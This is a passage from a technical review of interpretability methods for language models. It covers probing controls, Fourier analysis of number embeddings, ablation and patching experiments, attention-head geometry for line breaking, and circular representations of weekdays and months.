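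A more careful shuffle preserves the shortcut that the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a given hidden state from a chain of thought would succeed. Patches from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. On average, their probability of ranking a successful state above an unsuccessful one was higher by 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B. The equivalent control for a character count would be to shuffle counts only among tokens that are the same number of tokens from the last newline.

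### Untrained networks

A control with shuffled labels cannot show whether the model learned anything, because an untrained network's activations also contain information about its input. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained a transformer to read the digits of an integer n in base 8 and write the next term of the Collatz sequence, which is n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. Gomezjurado Gonzalez then tested whether linear classifiers could recover properties of integers the model had not seen in training, using the model's activations and two baselines.

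| Source of the vectors | n mod 16 | First digit of the next term |
|---|---|---|
| Input digits alone | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Untrained encoder | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| After 2,000 training steps | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| After 160,000 training steps | 1.000 | 0.995 |

In base 8, the remainder of n after division by 16 depends only on the last two digits, so a probe can recover it perfectly from any network that keeps track of the digits and their positions. The first digit of the next term can depend on many digits, and training does affect how well a probe predicts it. Classifiers trained on random labels scored at chance on every representation, so someone using only a shuffled-label control would have concluded that the model had learned n mod 16.

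*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging experiment that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish, turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher reinitialises the network B times with random weights, trains the same probe on each copy and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

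With 100 random networks, the smallest p-value the test can give is 0.0099. In BERT, an early transformer from Google, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer.

What a comparison with a random network shows depends on which weights are randomised. For the latitude and longitude of places, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m and randomised only the layers above them. A regression on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. So the trained layers do contribute to the probe's score, but much of what the probe finds is already in the embeddings.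 If the paper had also randomised the embeddings, the comparison would have shown only that this information comes from somewhere in the trained model.

### Reading one quantity through another

A probe on a trained network can also score well by using a quantity related to the intended one. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) tested for many quantities involved in arithmetic, such as the last digit of the answer, and could decode them in 89% of 1,620 cases. For most pairs of quantities, the probes' subspaces overlapped more than chance would predict, at average rates of 0.80 for addition and 0.90 for multiplication. This is partly because the quantities are functions of the same digits.

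Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, proposes a baseline for probing values that a model might compute from its inputs. If an activation contains only separate copies of two digits a and b, it has the form f(a) + g(b), and a linear probe on it can do no better than the same probe on one-hot encodings of a and b. A higher score means that the network has combined the digits, but not that it has computed the probed value. In Qwen2.5-7B, just before the model wrote the result of a sum or difference, linear probes could read four random functions of the two digits with at least 99% accuracy, so such probes would have supported almost any hypothesis about what the model was computing.

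Another approach is to reverse the regression and predict the activation from known features of the input. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) introduced this method, called an encoding probe, in *Beyond Decodability*. For text, the features included a standard vector for each word, its grammatical category and its depth in the syntax tree. The researchers fitted a ridge regression with all the features and measured the unexplained variance, 1 − R². They then removed one group of features, refitted, and took the increase in unexplained variance as that group's contribution. Most words have only one grammatical category, so a probe for grammar may succeed just by identifying the word. In that case, removing the grammatical features should change little as long as the word vectors remain.

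In BERT, removing the word vectors increased the unexplained variance most, but removing the grammatical features also increased it, so BERT's activations contain grammatical information that the word vectors do not provide. The results of the two kinds of probe differed more for a speech model that Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from the model's top layers, but those sounds explained almost none of the variance. Without the speaker's identity, the remaining features explained almost none of it either.

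The method has its own weaknesses, several of which Shen and colleagues list. It finds correlations, so it cannot establish what the model uses. Its results depend on which features the researchers include, and a group of features can explain more variance simply because it has more dimensions. Ridge regression is also linear in the features, which makes curves harder to capture. If a researcher enters an angle as a single number, it explains only 30% of the variance of a perfect circle. Giving every value its own indicator solves this, but a character count then has 150 dimensions, which makes it harder to compare with smaller groups of features.

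### Periodic structure without separable classes

Fourier analysis of number embeddings can be as misleading as a probe score. Fu and colleagues explain with a theorem how their LSTM could have a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer but no linearly readable last digit. The theorem concerns the embeddings e(n) of N integers and a period T that divides N. The Fourier transform at frequency ν is

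F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

and the power at period T, including its harmonics, is

Φ = ‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T − 1)/T)‖²

If we group the integers by their remainder after division by T, the variance of the group means is exactly Φ/N. A Fourier spectrum therefore measures how far apart the means are, but not whether the groups overlap.

If Φ is zero, logistic regression, the probe that Fu and colleagues use, cannot identify the remainder better than chance, because its best weights are zero when the groups have equal sizes and equal means. The first part of the theorem states this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. For example, if the even numbers are all at 0 and the odd ones are equally divided between −1 and 1, both means are 0, but a threshold at ½ classifies three quarters of the numbers correctly.

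The second part states that Φ can be as large as one likes while every linear classifier stays within any chosen margin of chance. The proof extends the construction from last digits and remaining digits to any period T. If r is the remainder of n and m counts the complete blocks of T integers before n, the numbers lie on a line at

e(n) = Ar + Bm

The mean for remainder r is Ar plus a constant, so Φ = A²N(T² − 1)/12, whatever the value of B. If B is greater than (T − 1)A, the blocks do not overlap, and the remainders repeat in the order 0, 1, …, T − 1 all along the line. A linear classifier with T classes can only cut the line into at most T intervals and assign one class to each. Within an interval, every complete cycle contains one correct answer out of T. Incomplete cycles at the T − 1 cuts add at most one correct answer each, so

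accuracy ≤ 1/T + (T − 1)/N

For the last digits of the integers from 0 to 999, the limit is 10.9%.

With A = 1 and B = 10, e(n) is n, the ordinary number line. Its spectrum has power at period 10 because numbers ending in 9 are on average 9 larger than numbers ending in 0, but it has no peak there. Fu and colleagues also plot an example with a peak, using A = 5 and B = 31, and the best linear accuracy is still about 10.9%.

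Real embeddings have many dimensions, so the result depends on the directions in which the groups scatter. Fu and colleagues consider the direction in which the variance between groups is largest relative to the variance within them. Given Φ and the smallest within-group variance in any direction, this ratio is still uncertain by a factor of up to (T − 1)c, where c is the largest within-group variance divided by the smallest. In the LSTM, c was 8,569. When the researchers added residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward as in a transformer, c fell to 1,048 and the probe began to work.

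The probe scores are values of Cohen's kappa, 100 × (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T), where T is the number of classes. For the last digit, residual connections raised the LSTM's score from chance (0) to 39. The transformer's score of 85 corresponds to an accuracy of 87%.

Fu and colleagues then trained the same 300-million-parameter transformer on altered versions of its 10 billion tokens of web text, or with limits on which tokens it could attend to.

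| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers within reach of one another | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers within reach of one another | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| No number within reach of another | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
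| Every number redrawn at random by its overall frequency | chance |

The Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained in every condition. They also appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The peaks alone are therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about last digits beyond these frequencies. The classes became separable only when numbers appeared with the words that normally surround them, and they were more separable when the model could also relate those numbers to others.

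Training on arithmetic also produced separable classes. The tokenizer splits sums of up to nine digits into groups of three, so each output token requires addition modulo 1,000. Training on these sums made the probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 nearly perfect. The probes stayed near chance when the sums were below 1,000 and every number was one token, and the spectrum varied with the optimiser and the random seed.

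### When a linear probe fails

A low score can also mislead. In the same experiments, the original transformer had a kappa of 85.4 for the last digit but only 63.5 for the remainder after division by 5. The last digit determines that remainder, so predicting the digit first and then calculating the remainder gives a kappa of at least 84. The representation therefore contained information about the remainder that a single linear step could not extract as well. This may be because digits with the same remainder, such as 2 and 7, are on opposite sides of a circle of period 10.

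Information can also be hard to find because its effect on the activation is small. Shalev Merin made ten copies of each of a set of mathematical word problems, identical except for the last digit of one number. At the final token of the prompt, a standard probe tested on kinds of problem not in its training data identified this digit with only 12% to 27% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. Shalev Merin then subtracted the average activation of the ten copies from each copy's activation, which removes everything they share. The same kind of probe then reached 92% to 97% accuracy in one model and averaged 79% to 88% in three others. Without the subtraction, the best standard probe trained on about 45,000 questions reached 52%.

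The copies differ only in the digit, so this is strong evidence that the activation contains the digit. The method needs all ten versions of a prompt, so it cannot decode a new prompt on its own. For a character count, researchers could similarly compare lines that differ only in the length of one earlier word. That comparison would help explain Gemma-3-4B's low probe score.

A probe can even miss information that affects the output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf of function vectors. Adding these vectors to a model's activations makes the model perform a task. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output even though a two-layer probe and two methods for translating activations into token predictions all failed to decode the answer.

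## Ablation, patching and attention weights as tests of use

Probes and PCA describe activations that a model has already produced. To test whether the model depends on a curve, researchers change activations partway through its computation and measure the effect on its output. They can also examine the weights of the attention heads that read those activations. Both methods give more direct evidence of use than decoding does, but a positive result often supports a narrower claim than "the model uses the curve".

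### Removing the count subspace

Ablation deletes whatever an activation contains in a chosen subspace. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the ablated activation is

x′ = x − U Uᵀ x

and the remaining layers run as usual on x′. Gurnee and colleagues did this at one early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the top k principal components of the mean activations for the 150 character counts. They measured the loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct next token, and compared it with the loss after removing k random dimensions. Removing the count subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a newline.

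The model's newline predictions therefore depend on something in this subspace, and its predictions of other tokens depend on it much less. The result does not show that the shape of the curve matters, because ablation would do similar damage if the model stored the counts along a straight line in the same subspace.

Ablating a random subspace is also a lenient baseline. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random three-dimensional subspace contains on average 0.07% of an activation's squared length. The principal components of the means usually contain much more, so some of the damage from ablating them could come from changing the activation by a larger amount. Comparing the effect on newlines with the effect on other tokens is a better control, because a large arbitrary change should also make ordinary words harder to predict.

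That comparison also partly answers the objection that other features may share the subspace. Ablation removes those features along with the count, so if they mattered for predicting ordinary words, the loss on those words would have risen too. The objection still applies to features that matter mainly at line breaks, such as one that marks text as wrapped.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, repeated the ablation in Llama-3.1-8B, for which T-Tech had reported only correlational evidence. They removed the top three principal components of the count means at layer 5 and measured how many characters separated the model's first predicted newline from the correct line width. This error rose sharply at every width they tested, but removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

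### Substituting another count

Replacing one count with another is a more specific test, because it predicts which way the output should change. Gurnee and colleagues used the prompt in which "aluminum" does not fit on the line. The last token, "called", has a count of 42. For a range of other counts c, they replaced the activation with

a_patched = a_original − μ(42) + μ(c)

where μ(c) is the mean activation over all tokens with count c. They did this in three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens, because count features on "also" contributed to the prediction as well. To keep the two tokens consistent, they gave "also" a count six lower than that of "called".

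In one version they substituted the whole mean vector. In the other they changed only the six dimensions of the count subspace:

a_patched = a_original + P(μ(c) − μ(42))

where P projects a vector onto the six principal components. This six-dimensional change was enough to alter the model's decision to break the line. With its space and full stop, " aluminum." takes ten characters, so it fits on a 50-character line if the count is 40 or less. The true count is just above that limit.

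The objection about shared features applies less to substitution than to ablation, because the formula adds only the difference between two averages and leaves everything else in those six dimensions unchanged. The patched activation should also resemble one the model might produce for a token with count c, whereas an ablated activation may be unlike any the model normally produces.

The averages for two counts can still differ in other ways, such as the number of tokens since the last newline. The substitution therefore shows that the model responds to the count or to something that varies with it.

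The experiment also does not show that the model depends on the bend in the curve. The decision in this prompt should change near a count of 40, and the curve is almost straight from 42 to 40, so a model that read the count along a single direction could respond the same way. Researchers could test this by changing only the coordinate along a linear probe's direction and comparing the result with that of the six-dimensional substitution across many line widths.

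Gurnee and colleagues repeated both experiments with the number of characters remaining, which occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Ablating that subspace again had a large effect only before newlines, and substituting other values on the last token of the "aluminum" prompt changed the newline prediction.

### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a particular curve rather than a whole subspace. They modelled the activation on the token for a number a as

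helix(a) = C B(a)

where B(a) contains a itself and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C places these nine functions in the residual stream. Periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the Fourier spectrum of GPT-J's activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark added 100 because it was also strong and because people write numbers in base 10. Since the sine of period 2 is zero for every integer, only eight of the nine functions contribute.

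To fit C at each layer, they ran the model on sums a + b with both a and b between 0 and 99. They used PCA to reduce the activations on the first number's token to 100 dimensions, and linear regression to predict those 100 coordinates from B(a). They then mapped the fitted coefficients back into the full residual stream.

They then gave the model a sum with a different first number, a′ + b, and replaced the activation on that number's token with helix(a). If the helix contains what the later layers need, the model should now favour the answer a + b. The measure was

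logit difference = logit of a + b with the patch − logit of a + b without it

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged the logit difference over 100 pairs of prompts that the model could answer correctly. For comparison, they patched in the real activation for a, its first nine principal components, the waves without the linear term, and a fitted polynomial of degree 9. The table gives the largest effect at any layer of GPT-J for addition and five other tasks.

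| Task | Real activation | Helix | Waves only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

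For addition, the helix has 86% of the real activation's effect, compared with 74% for the principal components and 37% for the polynomial. Relative to a token whose logit stays the same, a logit difference of 7.21 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1,350, and a difference of 3.09 multiplies them by 22.

The polynomial is a useful comparison because it can follow almost any slowly bending curve but not the fast waves. A wave of period 10 crosses zero 20 times between 0 and 99, and a polynomial of degree 9 can do so at most nine times. The gap between 3.09 and 7.21 is therefore evidence that GPT-J's addition depends on the fast waves, which a smooth sequence such as a random walk would not have. Removing the linear term lowers the effect only to 6.83, so the circles matter much more for addition than the axis of the helix.

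Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked whether nine functions could fit any set of activations. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no causal effect. When they fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and patched it in for the remaining 20%, it still did better than the principal components. They also fitted a curve with only the period of 100 to all numbers that do not end in 3. The missing numbers fell roughly where the curve predicted, with 93 between 89 and 95.

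Removing the helix's dimensions from the residual stream impaired addition about as much as removing the whole activation. Together with the patching results, this is good evidence that GPT-J's addition depends mainly on the information in the helix.

The same claim does not hold for numbers in general, because the principal components outperform the helix on three of the six tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for x. In division, even the polynomial does as well as the helix. GPT-J's activations must therefore contain other information about numbers that these tasks use. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude much the same.

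### What reads the helix

To study the next steps in addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark selected the 4,587 neurons in GPT-J's MLP layers with the largest estimated effects, about 1% of the total. When they fixed all the other neurons at their averages, the model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. The inputs to the selected neurons vary periodically with a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced those inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

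GPT-J's mistakes also fit this account. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The waves of period 2, 5 and 10 have the same values for two answers that differ by 10, so only the slower parts of the representation can separate them.

Another calculation suggests why a straight line would not be enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. On numbers from 0 to 99, even an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, too large to identify the correct integer reliably.

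Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model combines the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, much as one adds angles on a clock. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b reproduces the effect of GPT-J's last-token activations better than 27 principal components do. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, but they suspect that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The evidence for a helix of the sum is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, although Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama computes sums with waves of periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

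### Comparing two curves in an attention head

Patching can show that a change reaches the output without revealing which component reads it. The weights of an attention head can help to answer that question. When a token with activation x looks back at an earlier token with activation y, the head computes the score

s = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

apart from a constant factor. The matrices W_Q and W_K are part of the trained model. A softmax function converts the scores for all earlier tokens into shares of the head's attention.

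To place a newline, Haiku has to compare the character count on the current token with the line width, which it represents on earlier newline tokens. Gurnee and colleagues trained one linear probe for each count and one for each width. They then took what they call a boundary head, which activates features signalling that the line is about to end, and multiplied the count probes' weight vectors by its W_Q and the width probes' by its W_K.

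In the residual stream, the vector for each count is most similar to the vector for the same line width, but the highest cosine similarity is about 0.25. Multiplying the vectors by the boundary head's weights raises the highest similarity to about 1 and matches each count to a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the count is just below the line width. A random head from the same layer shows almost no structure.

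The regular offset is better evidence than the similarity of 1. If a head's weights compress two curves into a few dimensions, some points on one curve may easily have the same direction as points on the other by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for each count from 40 to 150 matching a slightly larger width. One set of weights produces this offset at every width, so the head does not need a separate rule for lines of 60, 80 or 100 characters.

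This is the strongest evidence that Haiku uses the curve's geometry, because if counts and widths were represented along straight lines, they could not produce a peak just before the end of a line of text.

The analysis relies on probe weights rather than the activations the head receives, so Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much attention boundary heads give the newline at different distances from the end of the line. Each head's response peaks at a different distance, as expected from the weights. Ringing also adds smaller peaks to the scores, but the softmax suppresses them. A token with a score 7 lower than another's gets only about 0.1% as much attention.

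### Why one boundary head is not enough

A boundary head's response rises to a peak and then falls, so two distances on opposite sides of the peak can produce the same output. One of Haiku's heads responds about the same when 5 characters remain as when 17 do. The response also changes slowly near the peak, which makes neighbouring distances there hard to distinguish.

Haiku solves this problem with several heads that have different offsets.

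| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output varies most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

Each head's output lies almost on a line, so its contribution is roughly a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the distance. The three heads' vectors point in different directions, and the sum of their outputs follows a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values. Boundary heads usually come in sets of about three with similar relative offsets, and Haiku has such sets in several layers.

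The character count arises in a similar way. Each important first-layer head writes roughly along one line, and their outputs add up to a curve. For the first few tokens after a newline, each head attends only to the newline. It then spreads its attention over more recent tokens, up to a limit that differs between heads.

The heads' output weights turn this pattern into an estimate of the count. They multiply a number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, and adjust the result if the tokens within the head's reach are longer or shorter than average. This correction helps resolve the ambiguity in the substitution experiment, because a model that tracked only the number of tokens would not need to correct for their length.

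### Twist and order in open models

Bassi and Tomar looked for similar computations in three open models by scoring every attention head. For each value v of a quantity, they multiplied the mean activation by the head's query matrix to get W_Q μ(v). They then calculated

twist = 1 − correlation between the distances before and after multiplication

using the distances between all pairs of means. Their ordinality score is the absolute rank correlation between the values and the positions of the transformed means on their first principal component. It is 1 if the means are in perfect order and near 0 if the order is lost. The table gives the highest twist score of any head.

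| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation level | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table row | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
| Numeric magnitude | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

In Qwen3-4B, the heads with the highest twist for indentation have ordinality scores of at least 0.77, but those for numeric magnitude score at most 0.23. Bassi and Tomar conclude that the indentation heads rearrange the curve while keeping its order, as in Haiku, and that the numeric heads rearrange it without clear structure.

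The twist score doesn't measure twisting in Gurnee and colleagues' sense, in which Haiku's boundary head rotates one curve to line up with another. A pure rotation leaves every distance within a curve unchanged, so its twist score would be zero. A high score means the head stretches or discards some directions. Bassi and Tomar also examine only the query side of the head and one quantity at a time, so their scores can't show whether a head compares two quantities.

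The ordinality result is weaker than it looks because there are only six indentation levels. About one in ten random orderings of six items has an absolute rank correlation of at least 0.77. Many heads exceeding that value is also less surprising than it would be if they were independent, because they all transform the same six means. If the means were already in order before the multiplication, a high score would show only that the head preserved that order.

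Bassi and Tomar attribute the low twist for bracket depth to the embeddings, which they think already place the tokens correctly. A simpler explanation is that depth 0 is an outlier. The other depths have nearly identical means, so most of the variation in distance is between depth 0 and the rest. Any head that preserves this one contrast will have a low twist score.

### Patches scored by a probe

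Bassi and Tomar also patched the subspace spanned by the top three principal components of the means. They replaced a token's coordinates in this subspace with those of a token with a different value, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They then measured how much a linear probe's accuracy fell.

For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, accuracy fell from 0.926 to 0.434, while patching three random directions had almost no effect. For table columns in Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 0.942 to 0.111. Bassi and Tomar write that the drop was more than 28 times larger than with random directions in every case, but their figures for numeric magnitude in Qwen3-4B give a ratio of only about 7 (22.2 against 3.10).

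These patching experiments test decodability rather than use. The probe reads the patched activation directly, so the model's later layers don't affect the result. If most of the information about indentation lies in the three patched dimensions, replacing them will mislead the probe even if the model ignores those dimensions. Bassi and Tomar say that the test measures how concentrated the information is, and that they did not examine the effect on the model's behaviour. Running the remaining layers on the patched activation and checking the predicted indentation would test whether the model uses these dimensions.

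### Dormant pathways

A patch can change the model's output and still give a false account of how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch part of an activation. If x_A and x_B are activations for two prompts and v is a vector of length 1, patching from A into B along v gives

x_patched = x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v

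A simple example is a network that takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value also equals x but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

Suppose that a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in information from a run on 5. Copying the third value correctly gives an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5, although this direction does not involve the third value. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses variation in the first value to activate the second, which is a dormant pathway.

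Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Their test sentences introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John is giving something to the other person, so the correct next word is "Mary". The model has to track which name came first. The team used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The table gives the reduction in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100%, the right name's logit is on average no higher than the wrong name's.

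| What the researchers patched | Reduction | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

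The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation cannot affect its output. Removing the trained MLP direction's component in those dimensions eliminates most of the direction's effect. In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads cannot read makes little difference. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching the residual stream, because later layers cannot bypass it at that token.

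Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test would also reject good directions. In the small network, they take the direction of the third value, which everyone accepts as correct, and remove the part that cannot affect the output. They calculate that patching along what remains changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

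That calculation does not support their objection. It uses the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), without rescaling it to length 1. The vector's squared length is 0.2, so this alone reduces the patch to a fifth of its proper size. After rescaling, the output is 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the small network can't show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues' more general argument is better. Natural activations also vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a direction that faithfully represents a variable may have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% rate of changed predictions as a failure to find any relevant structure in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues answer that a component can matter without changing the prediction by itself, since several such components could change it together.

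One experiment supports Makelov and colleagues on the main point. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect on the output. Finding such a direction is therefore not evidence that the model learned to use it. The two groups agree on the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues also found a direction that changed about 70% of predictions as intended.

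The count substitution in Haiku is less exposed to this problem, partly because it takes place in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues also chose the six directions for how much the means vary along them, not for their effect on the output. Principal components with non-zero variance are combinations of the centred means, so a dormant direction along which the means do not differ is perpendicular to all of them, and the substitution cannot activate it. The substitution could still activate a dormant direction along which the means differ slightly, but the effect should be small.

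### When a patch has no effect

A patch that fails to change the output is hard to interpret. Makelov and colleagues note that normally inactive components can take over when researchers disable others. The model may also store the same information elsewhere.

Todd and colleagues obtained a more informative null result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to predict line breaks, which reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6. When they copied just the three coordinates of the count helix from the fine-tuned model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9. Ablation at the same layer had a large effect, so the model does seem to depend on the count there. Most of the improvement from fine-tuning probably lies outside these three coordinates.

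*Repetition, Not Length* (2026) studied text-to-speech models that lose track of repeated words, and patched a direction that was supposed to contain the number of repetitions. In one model, Llasa-8B, patching from a run with the same count disrupted the output as much as patching from a run with a different count (median shifts of 0.246 and 0.217). The patch was therefore disrupting the output by inserting activity from another run, not by changing the count, so it failed as a test and the paper draws no causal conclusion from it.

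A similar control would be useful for the character count. Researchers could swap the six count coordinates between two tokens that are both 42 characters into a line, in prompts with the same line width. If those coordinates contain little besides the count, the newline prediction should hardly change.

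## Weekdays and months: a circle that the addition does not use

Language models represent weekdays and months in circles, and moving a day around its circle changes a model's answer to questions such as "What day is three days after Saturday?" If the seven days are equally spaced, this question can be solved by turning three sevenths of the way around the circle, from Saturday to Tuesday. Llama-3.1-8B instead does the addition in base ten and then converts the total to a day or month.

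### Finding circles without labels

Engels and colleagues found the circles without labelling any text. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a sparse dictionary like the one Gurnee and colleagues used for the character count. Two dictionary directions could span the plane of a circle, but almost every point on the circle would then need both. Training favours using few directions at a time, so the dictionary tends to end up with many directions spread round the plane instead. A circle should therefore appear as a group of similar directions.

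Engels and colleagues grouped the directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA on the results. In GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected about half by eye. They found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. In the open model Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 groups from layer 8 and found clear circles only for weekdays and months. Among the months, tokens for "winter" fell between December and January.

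The circles usually appear on components 2 and 3. The first component measures how strongly the group is active, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. Some circles will appear by chance among hundreds of plots, but they are unlikely to have the days and months in order by chance. Word co-occurrence alone can produce such circles, so their existence is not evidence about how a model does arithmetic.

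Engels and colleagues gave three models, including GPT-2, prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", and took the highest-scoring day or month as each model's answer.

| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for both quantities but does no better than guessing.

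### Moving a day round its circle

To test whether the two stronger models use their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the activation on the token that names the starting day. Let x be that activation, and let W be the matrix that projects it onto the top five principal components. On those five coordinates they trained a Fourier probe P with a period of 7, which they call a circular probe. Its target for day number a is circle(a) = (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)). To replace the day with another day a′, they set the activation to

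x_new = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (circle(a′) − P W x̄)

x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, and P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, maps a point on the circle back to five coordinates. (The published formula omits P W before the last x̄, but the dimensions match only if they are included.) Outside the plane of the circle, the new activation equals the average. If the model now answers as though the prompt named day a′, two coordinates are enough to determine which day it starts from.

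They made 294 such substitutions for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. In the early layers, replacing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt with the new day or month, especially for weekdays. It usually had more effect than swapping the five principal components, but that comparison is uneven because the five-component swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other trace of the original day or month. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day or month to the last token of the prompt.

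The plane from the sparse dictionary also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average logit difference was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with the ordinary circular probe. A more negative number means a larger effect. When the researchers reused the layer 8 probes at layer 6, the ordinary probe had no useful effect (0.03), but the dictionary's plane still worked (−2.32). The dictionary learned its directions from general text, so the plane is unlikely to be an artefact of fitting a probe to 49 prompts.

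They also placed the activation at points throughout the plane, from the centre of the circle to twice its radius. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, and they conclude that the angle encodes the day. But a layer with one weight vector for each day would give the same result, because each of seven evenly spaced vectors scores highest in its own sector. So this experiment does not show whether the model adds to the angle or only distinguishes seven positions.

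The evidence about how the models add was weaker. On the last token, where both models compute the answer, the top principal components showed no circle for it. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted the activations with a separate term for each starting day and each number of days, and subtracted the fit. At layer 25 of Mistral, PCA of the remainder gave a clear circle ordered by the answer. They suggested in an appendix that the model might use a "clock" or "pizza" algorithm, two trigonometric methods learned by small networks trained only on modular addition. The abstract, however, calls the circles "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks".

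### Where Llama-3.1-8B combines the inputs

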